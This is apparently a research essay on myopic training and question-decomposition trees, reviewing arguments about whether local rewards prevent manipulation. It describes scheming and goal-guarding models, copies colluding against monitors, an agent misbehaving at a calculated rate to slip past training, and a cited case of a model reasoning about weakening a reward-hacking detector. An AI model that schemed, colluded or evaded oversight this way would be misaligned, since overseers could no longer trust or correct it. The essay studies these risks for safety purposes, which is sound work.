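Ngo denied that the overseer's errors are independent, because the overseer judges every step by whether it will lead somewhere good. An overseer who is wrong about where the plan leads will be wrong about every step. If a single such error has a one in ten chance of occurring and would cause all ten approvals, the whole plan will be approved one time in ten. He thought the size of an error should be measured in the process that produces the approvals, not by the number of states it affects.

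The independent case is surely too optimistic for a single overseer with a fixed view of the goal. Using different people for different steps would help only if they didn't share the same mistake. Turner also pointed out that manipulating an overseer is different from seeking power, so a chain of manipulated approvals need not end in catastrophe. Ngo answered that an overseer who wants competent work has to approve some steps that gain power, because those steps are useful.

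### Seeing the payoff but not the harm

Five years later, Filan asked Lindner about the novel example. Lindner conceded that a manipulative policy could score best even under myopic training, but thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a model in small steps towards whatever scores slightly better now, but Ngo's example begins with a model that already plans to manipulate.

Filan answered with an admittedly unrealistic story that needs no such plan. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that is mildly toxic and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling woozy and giving a thumbs up, and so gives a thumbs up now. Training then pushes the AI towards slightly stronger versions. Lindner did not object to the logic and disputed only how often this would happen.

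From there they worked out when far-sighted approval fails. The overseer has to foresee that an action will pay off without seeing that it pays off for a bad reason. Suppose a component recommends who should service the hospital's new scanner. Hiring an independent technician scores 0.7. The manufacturer offers a dearer contract under which its own staff write the satisfaction reports and leave out most complaints. With invented scores:

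| What the overseer foresees | Score for the manufacturer's contract |
|---|---|
| Only the higher price | 0.5 |
| Excellent satisfaction reports | 0.9 |
| Excellent reports, written by the manufacturer's own staff | 0.2 |

The contract beats the technician only in the middle row. An overseer who foresees less is safe, and so is one who foresees more.

Lindner expected the middle case to be rarer than the other two, since it requires an overseer that predicts results well but understands poorly how they come about. A prediction market fits that description, because its prices can reflect a payoff without explaining it. Filan added the case of an AI that hands a task to something else that pursues goals, such as a company or another program. The overseer can be confident that the company will hit its target without knowing how. Forbidding the AI to do this would be difficult, because many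 ordinary actions, even talking to friends, set other goal-seekers to work. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and had no general answer to it.

Lindner did see some protection in judging from a distance. Someone who watches a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it should be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it. The protection works better for the chemical than for the novel, because an overseer can imagine taking a drug without feeling its effects, but has to read a persuasive paragraph in order to predict it word for word.

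### Waiting to see what happens

An overseer could avoid forecasting by waiting. Suppose an agent sends an email, and nobody can tell whether it was good until the reply arrives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the developer gives no reward for the email and a high or low reward when the reply arrives, and training credits the email for that later reward. Under strict myopic training, the overseer has to score the email at once. Shah suggested letting all the actions play out and then giving approval to each one separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because each action is still trained only on its own score, but the score reflects what happened afterward.

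Semi-myopia makes the overseer's job easier but makes multi-step manipulation possible again. Suppose an agent's first nine actions mislead the overseer into thinking that the tenth state is wonderful. The overseer then approves of all nine actions for leading there, and training reinforces them. The result is the same as if the training algorithm had passed credit back to the earlier actions. Shah agreed that a developer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should score the agent before it has taken that many. Ngo's novel example is meant to show that even scoring early isn't enough if the overseer forecasts what comes next.

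Farquhar and colleagues found this effect in an experiment with a language model handling loan applications. The model summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. In one version, the researchers scored each summary by giving it to a frozen model, which could no longer learn, and checking the loan decision that followed. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. Myopic training didn't prevent this, because the summary's score already included the result of the decision.

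A developer would make the same mistake in a tree by scoring each component on the root answer after a frozen copy of the other components completes the task. This would still reward the components for a shared outcome, although it would do so one component at a time.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| What the overseer bases approval on | What can get into the reward |
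|---|---|
| A prediction of how they would finish the task themselves | Little, but plans they couldn't carry out earn nothing |
| A prediction of how useful the action will be to the agent | Payoffs the overseer can foresee |
| The forecast of a stronger predictor, such as a market | Payoffs the overseer can't explain |
| The result when they finish the task in a simulator | Tricks they complete without noticing |
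| The result when the agent finishes it in a simulator | Any trick the simulator allows |
| The result when the agent finishes it for real | Everything, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases. In their blog post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that approval must not depend on an action's real consequences. In the comments, though, Shah would let the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that a click opens. They also credit Ngo with the worry, which they can't rule out, that each step towards a disastrous trick might look best to people.

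### When nobody judges the model's answer by its results

Hubinger replied that the novel-writing example fails under an imitation reward, which scores an answer by how closely it matches what the overseer wrote independently. The overseer may think hard about where their own opening paragraph will lead, but nobody forecasts where the model's paragraph will lead, so the model can't raise its score by planning propaganda for later. Ngo accepted this and added a note to his argument, but kept his conclusion because he doesn't expect imitative amplification to compete with other ways of training AI.

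Abram Demski was less sure that imitation escapes this objection. A myopic model that perfectly imitates a far-sighted planner behaves just like the planner, so Demski found it misleading to call that model myopic. He thought the important question was whether small errors in training can grow into large errors in the outcome. Independent errors in the answers of an HCH tree would be tolerable, but a wrong conclusion about what people value would not be if it influenced many answers further up the tree.

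Hubinger argued that the two models differ internally, because an imitator also copies the planner's quirks, while a model pursuing the planner's goal directly would not. Whether training produces the imitator is a separate question about motives. Hubinger's reply succeeds as an answer to Ngo's point about rewards, but only by holding the model to what the overseer would have written.

### Checkable answers and recommendations

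Ngo aimed his argument at agents that act in the world, not at models trained only to produce text, and he thought it applied less to systems that propose ideas, such as scientific theories. Many components of a tree therefore fall outside its main scope. For any component, one can ask whether the overseer must know what an answer will lead to before scoring it.

The overseer doesn't need a forecast to score a report of how many times scanner A failed last year. They can compare the report with the service records, and a report of 4 deserves the same score whether the hospital then buys A, buys B or closes. Because the reward doesn't depend on a forecast, Ngo's argument gives no reason to expect manipulation here. The equivalence still holds, but the far-sighted agent it describes would only want to report the number correctly.

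A question about the future can be just as safe. To score an estimate of how many people will ride the tram in 2040, the overseer needs a view about trams and cities, but not about the effects of the estimate itself, unless publishing it would change how many people ride.

A recommendation is different because its quality depends largely on its results. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of an AI that adds one feature to a company's software in each training episode. A programmer scores the feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. The AI can learn to simulate the company's future and choose the feature that brings the most users, so it pursues long-term growth even though it is never rewarded for what happens after the episode. If the programmer had checked only whether a function returns the right totals for a set of inputs, the score would not have depended on future users.

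Most trees need both kinds of answer. Someone has to decide which subquestions to ask and what to conclude from the replies, and an overseer can judge those choices only by their consequences. Even judging a factual report requires a little of this, since the overseer has to decide whether a detail such as the replaced cable is relevant enough to deserve credit. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for components near the root. In the original scanner example, the parent avoids the objection by applying a fixed rule about the number of failures, but a developer can write such a rule only if somebody already knows how the answers should determine the decision.

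## The objection that local training may not produce local motives

Ngo's objection was about how the overseer arrives at a score. Another objection applies even if every score is accurate and strictly local. Training can only reward what a component writes, but a component can write the same answer for many reasons.

The scanner component that values B at 0.05 reports honestly unless scanner A's true figure lies between 5.5 and 6 failures a year. If the true figures in training are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the component slants one report in twenty and loses an average of 0.025 each time, so its preference lowers its score by only about 0.001 per report on average. Training might eventually remove the preference, but noise in the overseer's scores could easily hide a difference that small.

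### Several motives behind one answer

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post by Alex Mallen, describes motives that could lead a model to earn the highest possible reward in training. A fitness-seeker wants the reward itself or something close to it, such as being deployed. A schemer wants something that comes later, and scores well so that it will still be in use by then. A model may instead have several narrower habits that together happen to score well.

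Suppose scanner A fails 4 times a year. A fitness-seeker reports 4 because that answer scores best. A schemer that wants hospitals to buy scanner B for years to come also reports 4, to keep training from changing it before it can influence those hospitals. A component that habitually copies figures from service records reports 4 as well. All three earn 1, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

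The habit would be harmless here, and it isn't a form of reward-seeking. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting that definition.

Mallen gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs extra reasoning, roughly "score well only while this serves my long-term goal", and training never uses the part about when to stop, so that part may weaken. But *Non-myopia stories* suggests that training could favor long-term goals, which can be simpler because they need no end date. For example, "collect as many stamps as possible" is shorter than the same goal with a midnight deadline. Likewise, a model in a tree may learn "help the hospital choose well" more easily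 than "score well on this subquestion and ignore what the hospital does with it".

Local training could even make a component care about its future answers. *Non-myopia stories* retells an argument by Hubinger about a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal. Suppose a component prefers to give low failure figures and cares only about its present answer. It reports 3 when the truth is 4, and loses 0.1 in reward. Training could recover the 0.1 by correcting that preference. It could also do so by making the component care about its future answers, since the component might then report 4 for now to keep training from changing it. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps towards higher reward, might produce either change. It is unknown which is easier to reach inside a real model.

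Local rewards do help select a local motive in one respect. When a developer gives a single reward at the end of a task, a model that cares about its present action behaves like one that cares about the whole task. Rewarding each action differently can make the two behave differently. Mallen suggests developers could use MONA for this, since it adds a separate approval score to each action. A model that cared only about one action might be safer, because it could hardly take over the world in one action and might find it harder to collude across actions. Mallen isn't much reassured by this, and calls the arguments that collusion would be difficult very fragile.

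### One set of weights

When the components of a tree are copies of one model, the developer scores each answer separately, but all the scores adjust the same weights. The model's concept of itself also may not be limited to a single call.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) examines how broadly a reward-seeking model might define itself. Such a model might seek reward only for the present episode, or for every copy that runs on the same weights. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, so in a tree with local rewards each answer is its own episode. The text that models learn from tends to refer to an AI by one name, as if it were one individual, and developers train models to keep a consistent character. A model may therefore start reward-based training already regarding all its copies as itself.

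If the episodes are isolated, training doesn't correct a component's desire to help its copies, because it never loses reward for a desire it can't act on. If the episodes interact, helping a copy usually lowers the component's own reward. The post gives the example of confessions, in which a model does a task and then, in a separate episode with its own reward, has to say honestly whether it cheated. A model that cares about both episodes may hide the cheating so that developers don't stop it, which lowers its score on the confession. The same holds when several copies write code together and each is rewarded only for its own part.

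In a tree with local rewards, a component that spends part of its answer helping another component lowers its own score, so training reduces the habit. This counts in the tree's favour, but the model may still care about its copies and have learned not to show it. The post calls this goal-guarding, in which the model accepts less reward for its copies now so that training doesn't change its motives.

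### A test with a prisoner's dilemma

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners trained only on their present reward ignore the future. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own later inputs. A news recommender causes such a shift if it drives away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the learner to act on it.

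In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round and costs the agent 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as failure. They set every learner to value only its present reward, and the outcome depended on how they trained it:

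| Training method | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Almost always defected |
| REINFORCE inside population-based training | Often cooperated in large populations |
| REINFORCE inside a second REINFORCE loop | Cooperated if the outer loop added up several rounds |
| Q-learning | Cooperated 80–90% of the time in 3 of 5 runs |

REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely the more reward it earns. Population-based training runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Failures were more common with short intervals because there were more rounds of selection.

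The outer loop matters because it compares whole agents rather than single actions. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every round. Cooperating now then earns p − 1 on average, and defecting now earns p − 0.5. Defecting earns 0.5 more whatever p is, so a method that compares actions trains the agent to defect. But the agent's average reward over all rounds is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p, so a method that compares whole agents favours those that cooperate more often.

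Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every round and so never added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so its present reward tends to be higher. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, can learn to cooperate in a similar way without any outer loop. When an agent has been cooperating for a while, cooperation earns about 0, and when it switches to defecting, defection soon earns about −0.5. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the agent would have learned that defecting is better.

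One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain REINFORCE, though groups of 10 learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but the recommender also changed readers' interests faster and further. Context swapping didn't work well there.

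These agents were tiny. The policy trained with REINFORCE on the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number. The results are weak evidence of what a large language model would come to want, but they show that setting the horizon to one step doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. *Two concepts of an episode* (2023) accordingly ends an episode at the horizon to which the training updates are causally sensitive, which may not be the horizon the developer intended.

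A developer could add an outer loop to a tree without noticing. Suppose they train ten versions of M on local rewards and keep the one with the highest total. They would keep a version that gives one-word reports to make the person easier to imitate, and so scores 1.55 over two answers instead of 1.4. Choosing the version with the best root answers instead would reintroduce a shared outcome reward. *Non-myopia stories* compares ordinary tuning by engineers to a weak outer loop, and leaves open whether such tuning selects strongly enough to matter.

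### The button game

Even a model that truly cares only about its present reward may act for the benefit of later episodes. In the button game from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing earns 1 now and costs the agent in the next episode 10. What the present agent receives also depends on whether its predecessor pressed:

| | Predecessor pressed | Predecessor refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses | −9 | 1 |
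| Agent refrains | −10 | 0 |

Pressing is better by 1 in both columns, and the agent can't change what its predecessor did, so an agent that counts only what its action causes will press.

But an agent that believes its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does compares only the −9 and 0 described earlier, so refraining looks better by 9. This way of reasoning is called superrationality.

A slight resemblance between the agent and its predecessor is enough to make the agent refrain. Let a be the chance that the predecessor pressed if the agent presses, and b the chance that it pressed if the agent refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b, so the agent refrains whenever a − b is more than 0.1. The first agent in the series has no predecessor and loses 1 by refraining, but it may refrain anyway if it can't be sure it is the first.

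In another version, pressing takes 10 from every agent after timestep 1000, and the agent doesn't know which timestep it is in. If it gives probability q to being past 1000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q. At q = 0.12 that is −0.2, so the agent refrains, as it would for any q above 10%. Because the penalty might fall on the agent itself, it refrains without reasoning about copies, and an agent that counts only causal effects does the same.

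Xu and Hubinger also describe an agent with two buttons. The first ends the game and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent before it. The agent might press the second button because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. They suggest that in real training, such agents might trade continued existence or deployment instead of points. Deployment may be unlikely for any one of them, but the benefit to a model that wants it could be vast.

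### The same game in a tree

Suppose each component answers a subquestion and checks a source cited by another component, and the overseer gives it one combined score for both tasks. Flagging an invented source adds 1 point to the checker's score and subtracts 10 from the score of the component that cited it. Suppose also that one component has invented a source and finds that the source it is checking is invented too.

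If a component considers only what its answer causes, it flags the invented source and earns 1 more point. If it reasons that its own checker is a copy and will do whatever it does, it expects to score 1 − 10 = −9 for flagging and 0 for staying silent. It therefore stays silent, as do all the other components, and every invented source gets through even though each component cares only about its own present score.

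The developer could have separate calls do the checking and score them only on that. If no copy will check a checker's own work, the checker gains nothing by being lenient. *Fitness-Seekers* similarly concludes that a model monitoring a copy of itself probably won't collude if it wants reward only for the present episode. Mallen expects this to fail once the copy's misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, since the monitor would no longer expect a reward for reporting it. A capable copy might also convince the monitor that it will reward collusion after taking over.

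The order of answers also matters. Once a parent has read its components' replies, which show whether they simplified their work for its benefit, its own choice is no longer evidence about theirs. Superrational reasoning therefore gives it less reason to cooperate in return. It might still cooperate if it follows a rule such as updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy an agent would have wanted before it learned anything.

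The timestep version corresponds to a component that can't tell where it is in training. Suppose it finds a loophole in the scoring and would get a reward of 1 for reporting it. The developer closes a reported loophole only for questions after the thousandth, where closing it lowers each component's reward by 10. The component's subquestion is unnumbered, and if the component assigns more than a 10% probability to being past the thousandth question, it doesn't report the loophole.

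### Reward-seekers and distant incentives

By 2026 researchers were asking similar questions about language models. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and adjusting behaviour to what the model believes the grader rewards. Such a model may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. On this definition, changing a reward-seeking model's beliefs about its grader should change its behaviour. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* followed a paper on measuring reward-seeking through "contrastive belief updates". The first problem it lists is whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, and it finds the strongest case for this in models that please the overseer now to achieve something later.

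There is still little evidence on whether such models look beyond the episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* cites one transcript in which a model was asked to write a prompt for detecting reward hacking. It reasoned about how to weaken the detector subtly, although nobody would use the detector on that episode. Researchers had built this model to exhibit reward hacking, so the post treats the transcript as weak evidence. It also mentions that Claude 4.6 Opus occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests a narrower idea of itself. For reward-seekers in the near future, it tentatively gives these probabilities:

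| What the model seeks | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reward on the present episode only | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, while protecting this motive from training | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode, without protecting the motive | 20% |

*Fitness-Seekers* suggests in a note that a model in the first row might still respond to offers from outside its training. A model that cares about reward at later dates might expect future AIs to take over and reward those that helped. A myopic model might instead believe that it is already in a simulation run by such an AI, which will reward it for helping. Mallen's February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, is devoted to the subject. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from May 2026, adds that many fitness-seekers would take few resources to satisfy, so people or other AIs might influence them with remote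 rewards without breaking into the company that runs them.

In the original scanner example, a component loses 0.2 in reward by slanting its report from 4 to 6. If it believed it had a 1% chance of being in a simulation that gives a reward of 30 for the slanted report, the expected gain of 0.3 would outweigh that loss, and it would slant the report. Nothing in the tree rewards this, so no causal influence diagram of the developer's reward would show the incentive.

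The main reply is that common training methods would teach a model not to cooperate with its copies. Redwood Research (2026) argued that a model seeking reward on the present episode will probably learn to follow causal decision theory. Only the present reward reinforces its actions, so training would weaken any tendency to give up that reward because its copies might do the same. A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same case for all policy-gradient training, provided the training situations are similar enough to those the models will face. Citing Krueger and colleagues, the comment predicts some collusion if developers select whole policies. These arguments agree with the arithmetic of the prisoner's dilemma, where comparing actions favours defection at every value of p.

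The reply works best against cooperation that lowers reward during training. In the tree with the invented sources, silent checkers earn 1 less than checkers that speak up, so training on each component's score should make silence rarer. The reply works less well against a distant offer. A model that slants reports during training in return for the offer loses reward, but training has nothing to correct if the model only has to behave well until deployment. Simulation beliefs remain a notable concern in the same comment for roughly this reason, since the imagined rewards may favour the same behaviour as the real ones. The comment also expresses doubt that training can keep a model from later changing itself into one that does cooperate.

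### Decision theories that ignore copies

Xu and Hubinger suggest building agents that are bad at this kind of reasoning. Such an agent would follow what they call a dumb decision theory. It would always defect against its copies, cheat on deals that depend on one agent predicting another, never doubt who or where it is, and refuse to pay for favours it would have received only if someone had predicted that it would pay. It would also never turn itself, or anything it builds, into an agent without these limits.

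Causal decision theory meets most of this description but fails the last condition. Agents that cooperate with their copies earn more in many of these games, so a causal agent that foresaw such games would have a reason to become an agent that cooperates.

One commenter felt "a sense of doom" at relying on AIs that grow more capable but stay dumb in chosen ways. Someone replied that such an agent need not be dumb by its own standards, because it sees the cooperators as throwing away reward. The commenter also thought it was too weak to require that the agent never doubt its position, since an agent can be quite certain that it is in a simulation. The agent would have to believe specifically that no intelligence had arranged its world, and the commenter doubted that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs that precisely.

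LCDT, which Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed, deals with self-modification by cutting the agent's links to its own later decisions as well as to other agents. In the original button game, an LCDT agent presses the button because it considers only causal effects. In the timestep version, it still refrains if q is above 0.1, because the possible penalty reaches it without passing through anyone's decision.

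*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* includes a game about an agent that can't tell training from deployment. In the simplest case there is one chance to misbehave in training and, if the agent behaves, one in deployment. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the game. Misbehaving in deployment earns 4, and behaving both times earns 0. The developer wants the agent to misbehave every time, because training will then expose it. But if the agent could fix in advance a probability d of misbehaving, it would expect

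d + 4d(1 − d) = 5d − 4d².

The agent's expected payoff is highest when it misbehaves with probability d = 5/8. That payoff is about 1.56, compared with 1 for always misbehaving, and the agent would get through training undetected three times in eight. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does affects the overseer in training, so it considers only the deployment payoff and misbehaves every time.

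The post also describes a weaker version of LCDT that cuts a path only after it has passed through one other decision. An agent using this version could again plan through others, and it failed on purpose in the repeated imitation game described earlier. A stricter version also cuts the links among all the other agents, but it can't model HCH because it treats each person in the tree as unable to influence the next. LCDT itself can imitate HCH, and Shimi and Hubinger see this as its main use.

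LCDT describes how an agent should choose, but developers would still have to train a model that chooses this way and recognises which parts of the world are agents. The post suggests that models trained on human text might recognise agents by default, or could learn to see them wherever people do, since people tend to see too many agents rather than too few. It offers no test of either idea.

### Looking inside the model

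If rewards can't separate the motives, a developer could try to observe them. *AI safety via market making* proposes that during training an overseer, helped by one of the models, should look for signs that a model is planning beyond the current step and penalise them as soon as they appear. Hubinger had earlier proposed much the same for amplification. These checks have to start early, because a model that was already deceptive would be a poor assistant to the overseer.

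Hubinger expects this check to be easier for per-step than for per-episode myopia. A debater has to plan across many statements, so an inspector will find multi-step planning and must then determine whether it stops at the verdict or continues into the next debate. A component in a tree gives one answer. If it is supposed to be myopic per step, any planning across its own later steps is a warning sign, so the inspector only has to detect whether such planning exists.

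The advantage shrinks when the subquestion requires planning. A component that recommends a maintenance schedule for scanner A has to think many steps ahead on the hospital's behalf. The inspector would have to distinguish a plan the component is describing from one it is carrying out, and both may use the same mechanisms inside the model.

A component that reasons superrationally could pass the inspection because it isn't planning any later step. The component that doesn't mention an invented source only compares two values of its present score, −9 and 0, and picks the higher. To catch this, the inspector would have to look for the belief that links the component's choice to its copies' choices. Knowing that a model is myopic also doesn't reveal its goal. Xu and Hubinger point out that an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button, and that any sequence of actions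 fits some myopic goal, though they think such goals are unlikely to arise in practice.

Developers can also test behaviour directly by truthfully offering a model control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container, which *Fitness-Seekers* calls an honest test. A model that wants only its present reward should accept and set that reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers not to deploy it afterwards. But the model may not believe the offer, and training against the result could teach it to disbelieve the next one. A model that wants influence in deployment also has a reason to decline, so discarding every model that accepts could leave the developer with one that declines because it cares about what happens later.

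## How a tree can be misled when no component has a motive

Even if the developer succeeds in making every component in the hospital's tree care only about the score for its current answer, the hospital may still get a misleading recommendation. Local rewards are meant to stop components from deliberately steering the result, but the people a tree imitates, the way it divides questions, and the answers it repeats can also make the result misleading.

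### Imitating someone who cares

Suppose scanner A averages 5.9 failures a year, and the overseer is an engineer who wants the hospital to buy scanner B. The engineer, when asked for the figure, writes 6, which is just enough to change the decision. Under an imitation reward, a component earns 1 for reporting 6 and 0.99 for reporting 5.9. The component has no motive to favor either scanner, but it slants its report because the engineer would have done so. The engineer may even mean well, rounding up because they believe A is dangerous.

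In November 2021, several people raised a general version of this problem with Hubinger in the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021). His plan began with finding a simple kind of myopic agent that could do everything people want from advanced AI but would never have a reason to deceive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, thought this first step was the whole difficulty. He argued that a powerful AI might have to design a tiny machine whose effects unfold over hours and days, so something in the system has to aim at distant results. Making the parts myopic would not help, in his view, any more than it helps that transistors contain no model of the future.

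The commenter TekhneMakre restated this as a conservation law, under which an AI whose plans succeed in bringing about chosen far-off results must have reasoned about those results. Yudkowsky endorsed this, as did Hubinger, whose myopic model could think as far ahead as imitating HCH required.

Another commenter, dxu, argued on Yudkowsky's behalf that this left a dilemma. A model that copies a process faithfully also copies any deception in it, but if it copies too coarsely to pick up the deception, it will probably miss the useful planning too, because deception and useful planning both come from reasoning about how to get results. Hubinger agreed that imitating something deceptive produces deception, and his solution was "just to not imitate something that would be deceptive".

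This reply gives myopia the narrower purpose of keeping training from adding new motives to the ones the model copies. Edouard Harris illustrated this with Bob, a clever man whom everyone trusts, and a software copy of Bob that gets a million subjective years to solve a problem. Myopia is meant to stop the copying from introducing deception, but the copy still pursues whatever Bob pursues, so the developer has to find a Bob who deserves that much trust. Yudkowsky was more worried about the copying. He expected imitated Bobs to be imperfect, and their imperfections to be fatal once they did vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitative amplification, where a model that behaves like Bob in training may have some other goal.

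John Wentworth, another participant, thought that an accurate imitation of people doing their normal work would be at least as safe as those people. HCH doesn't quite imitate normal work, because the people in it work on isolated subquestions and know each other only through short written answers.

A tree can acquire an aim that none of its people has. Christiano's post *universality and security amplification* describes a group that asks what the user wants, then which behaviour would best serve those values. Each question is harmless alone, but together they make the group optimise for its own description of the user's values, and it may then resist correction. In the hospital's tree, one component might report that the hospital wants as few interrupted scans as possible. Another might report, accurately, that the board is most likely to choose the better scanner if it hears an exaggerated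 failure rate. A parent who follows the second answer will mislead the board. Christiano thinks good sense won't be enough to avoid this, and that the people in the tree will have to understand which combinations of questions are dangerous.

A developer could reduce slanting by hiding the purpose of each subquestion. An engineer who is asked only for a count, and doesn't know that a purchase depends on it, can't slant the count towards B. But hiding the purpose also prevents people from seeing that someone higher in the tree has already asked the same question.

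### Questions that lead back to themselves

A commenter discussing market making gave an example of a three-level tree in which a person asks what 100 + 100 is. The person at the top passes on the question "What is 2 × 100?", and the second person passes on "What is 100 + 100?" The third person has nobody left to ask and guesses 150. The other two pass 150 back up as the root answer. A deeper tree wouldn't help if everyone kept swapping one question for the other, because the answer would still be a guess from the bottom.

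In training, a wrong answer can persist if the chain of questions has no bottom level. Suppose the overseer answers "100 + 100" by asking the model for "2 × 100", and answers "2 × 100" by asking it for "100 + 100". The model gets a perfect imitation reward whenever its two answers match, whether both are 200, 150 or any other number, so training won't correct them if they are wrong.

The result of training then depends on the model's initial answers and how they are updated. Suppose the model begins with x = 150 and y = 200. If each round of training replaces both answers with the overseer's, they swap forever. If each round moves them only halfway, both become 175 and stay there. The overseer could fix this by doing a little independent work. If they give 10% weight to their own sum of 200 when answering "100 + 100" and 90% to the model's reply, then x = 0.9y + 20 and y = x, and the only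 solution is x = y = 200.

Hubinger warned that when a tree has several stable answers, whatever selects among them could have a lot of influence over the result. The selection might depend only on the model's first guesses. But a slight hidden preference in the model could also decide the result, as it could with other ties in the score.

A commenter on Paul Christiano's original description of HCH imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined if chains of questions can go on forever. He thought that if one of the possible solutions was bad, someone would have to rule it out.

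The usual remedy, which Richard Kennaway suggested in the same comments, is for each person to ask only questions smaller than the one they received, with "smaller" defined so that every chain of ever-smaller questions must end. People answer the smallest questions directly, and every other answer depends only on answers to smaller questions, so each question has only one stable answer. For example, a person asked "What is 100 + 100?" can ask the smaller question "What is 1 + 1?" and append two zeros to the answer. The circle breaks the rule because two questions can't each be smaller than the other.

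Limiting the number of levels is not enough. In the example, each person has one fewer level below them than the person who asked them, so the process must stop, but the question never gets easier. Another of Christiano's commenters suggested passing down the whole chain of questions so far, so that a copy can recognise a circle and reply that it made no progress. In debate, an opponent can point out a circle if it is short enough to fit in the transcript.

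Outside arithmetic, people may not be able to tell which questions are smaller. "Is scanner A reliable?" might become "Do experienced technicians trust it?", then "Does it have a good record?", and then the first question again in different words. Hubinger thought a person could in principle break any question a computer can answer into smaller ones. The commenter who gave the 100 + 100 example replied that people wouldn't manage this in practice, and compared Hubinger's claim to saying that a person could in principle write a perfect reward.

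### Messages that people keep passing on

Even if every question shrinks, the answers still pass back up through many readers. Hubinger hopes that people will supply all the optimisation in HCH, which requires that none come from "memetic selection", in which ideas survive because people repeat them. One critic of HCH imagined a person near the bottom who ignores the subquestion and instead writes that whoever is at the top urgently needs to know something, then gives an argument. If the parent finds this convincing, they pass it on in good faith.

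The tree with ten levels and ten questions per person has a billion people at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there are 1,000 messages, and each has to get past nine readers to become part of the root answer. With invented passing rates:

| Chance that each reader passes it on | Messages at the bottom | Expected number in the root answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 990 | 0.0005 |
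| 90% | 10 | 3.9 |

Almost all the messages that reach the top of the tree come from the most persuasive 1%, although nobody was looking for persuasive ones. Each added level multiplies the number of messages by ten, so a deeper tree delivers more of any kind of message that over a tenth of readers pass on. This selects for truth only to the extent that readers find true messages more convincing than false ones. Rewarding each component only for its own answer doesn't prevent this, because a component that imitates a reader gets the full reward for passing on what that reader would have passed on.

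Strange strings of text that hypnotise the reader are unlikely to last, because a small copying error would break them. A gloomy message is more likely to last, since a reader who has become gloomy will write another one in their own words. Small omissions can spread in the same way. A report of "about eight failures, but from only three months of records" may lose its second half on the way up, because people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers and a confident answer is easier to repeat.

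The critic drew partly on experience of human institutions. Someone objected that economists mostly blame institutional failures on conflicts of interest, which copies of one person wouldn't have. The critic answered that startups of about 20 people had run into plenty of coordination problems, even though their members mostly weren't competing for credit. This is one person's experience, and startups aren't made up of copies, but it suggests that a shared goal isn't enough to prevent such problems. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano also worries that patterns spreading through a group could come to pursue their own goals. He thinks this is probably solvable, but found it complicated and confusing, and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

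### One error in many places

An ordinary mistake also does more harm when many components repeat it. When twenty components each report the failures of one part of scanner A, a shared bias of 0.2 moves the total by 4, as in the example of the overseer who liked reassuring reports. If each figure is instead off by 0.2 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.9.

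Demski was more worried about a single wrong answer that many others depend on. Suppose one component decides whether a stoppage of less than a minute counts as a failure, and all twenty reports use its decision. If it decides wrongly 1% of the time, all twenty reports are wrong together 1% of the time. If each of the twenty components decided independently with the same accuracy, at least one would be wrong 18% of the time, but they would almost never all be wrong. The parent could also spot an isolated error because the components would disagree, whereas with a shared error they agree and the parent has no reason to look further.

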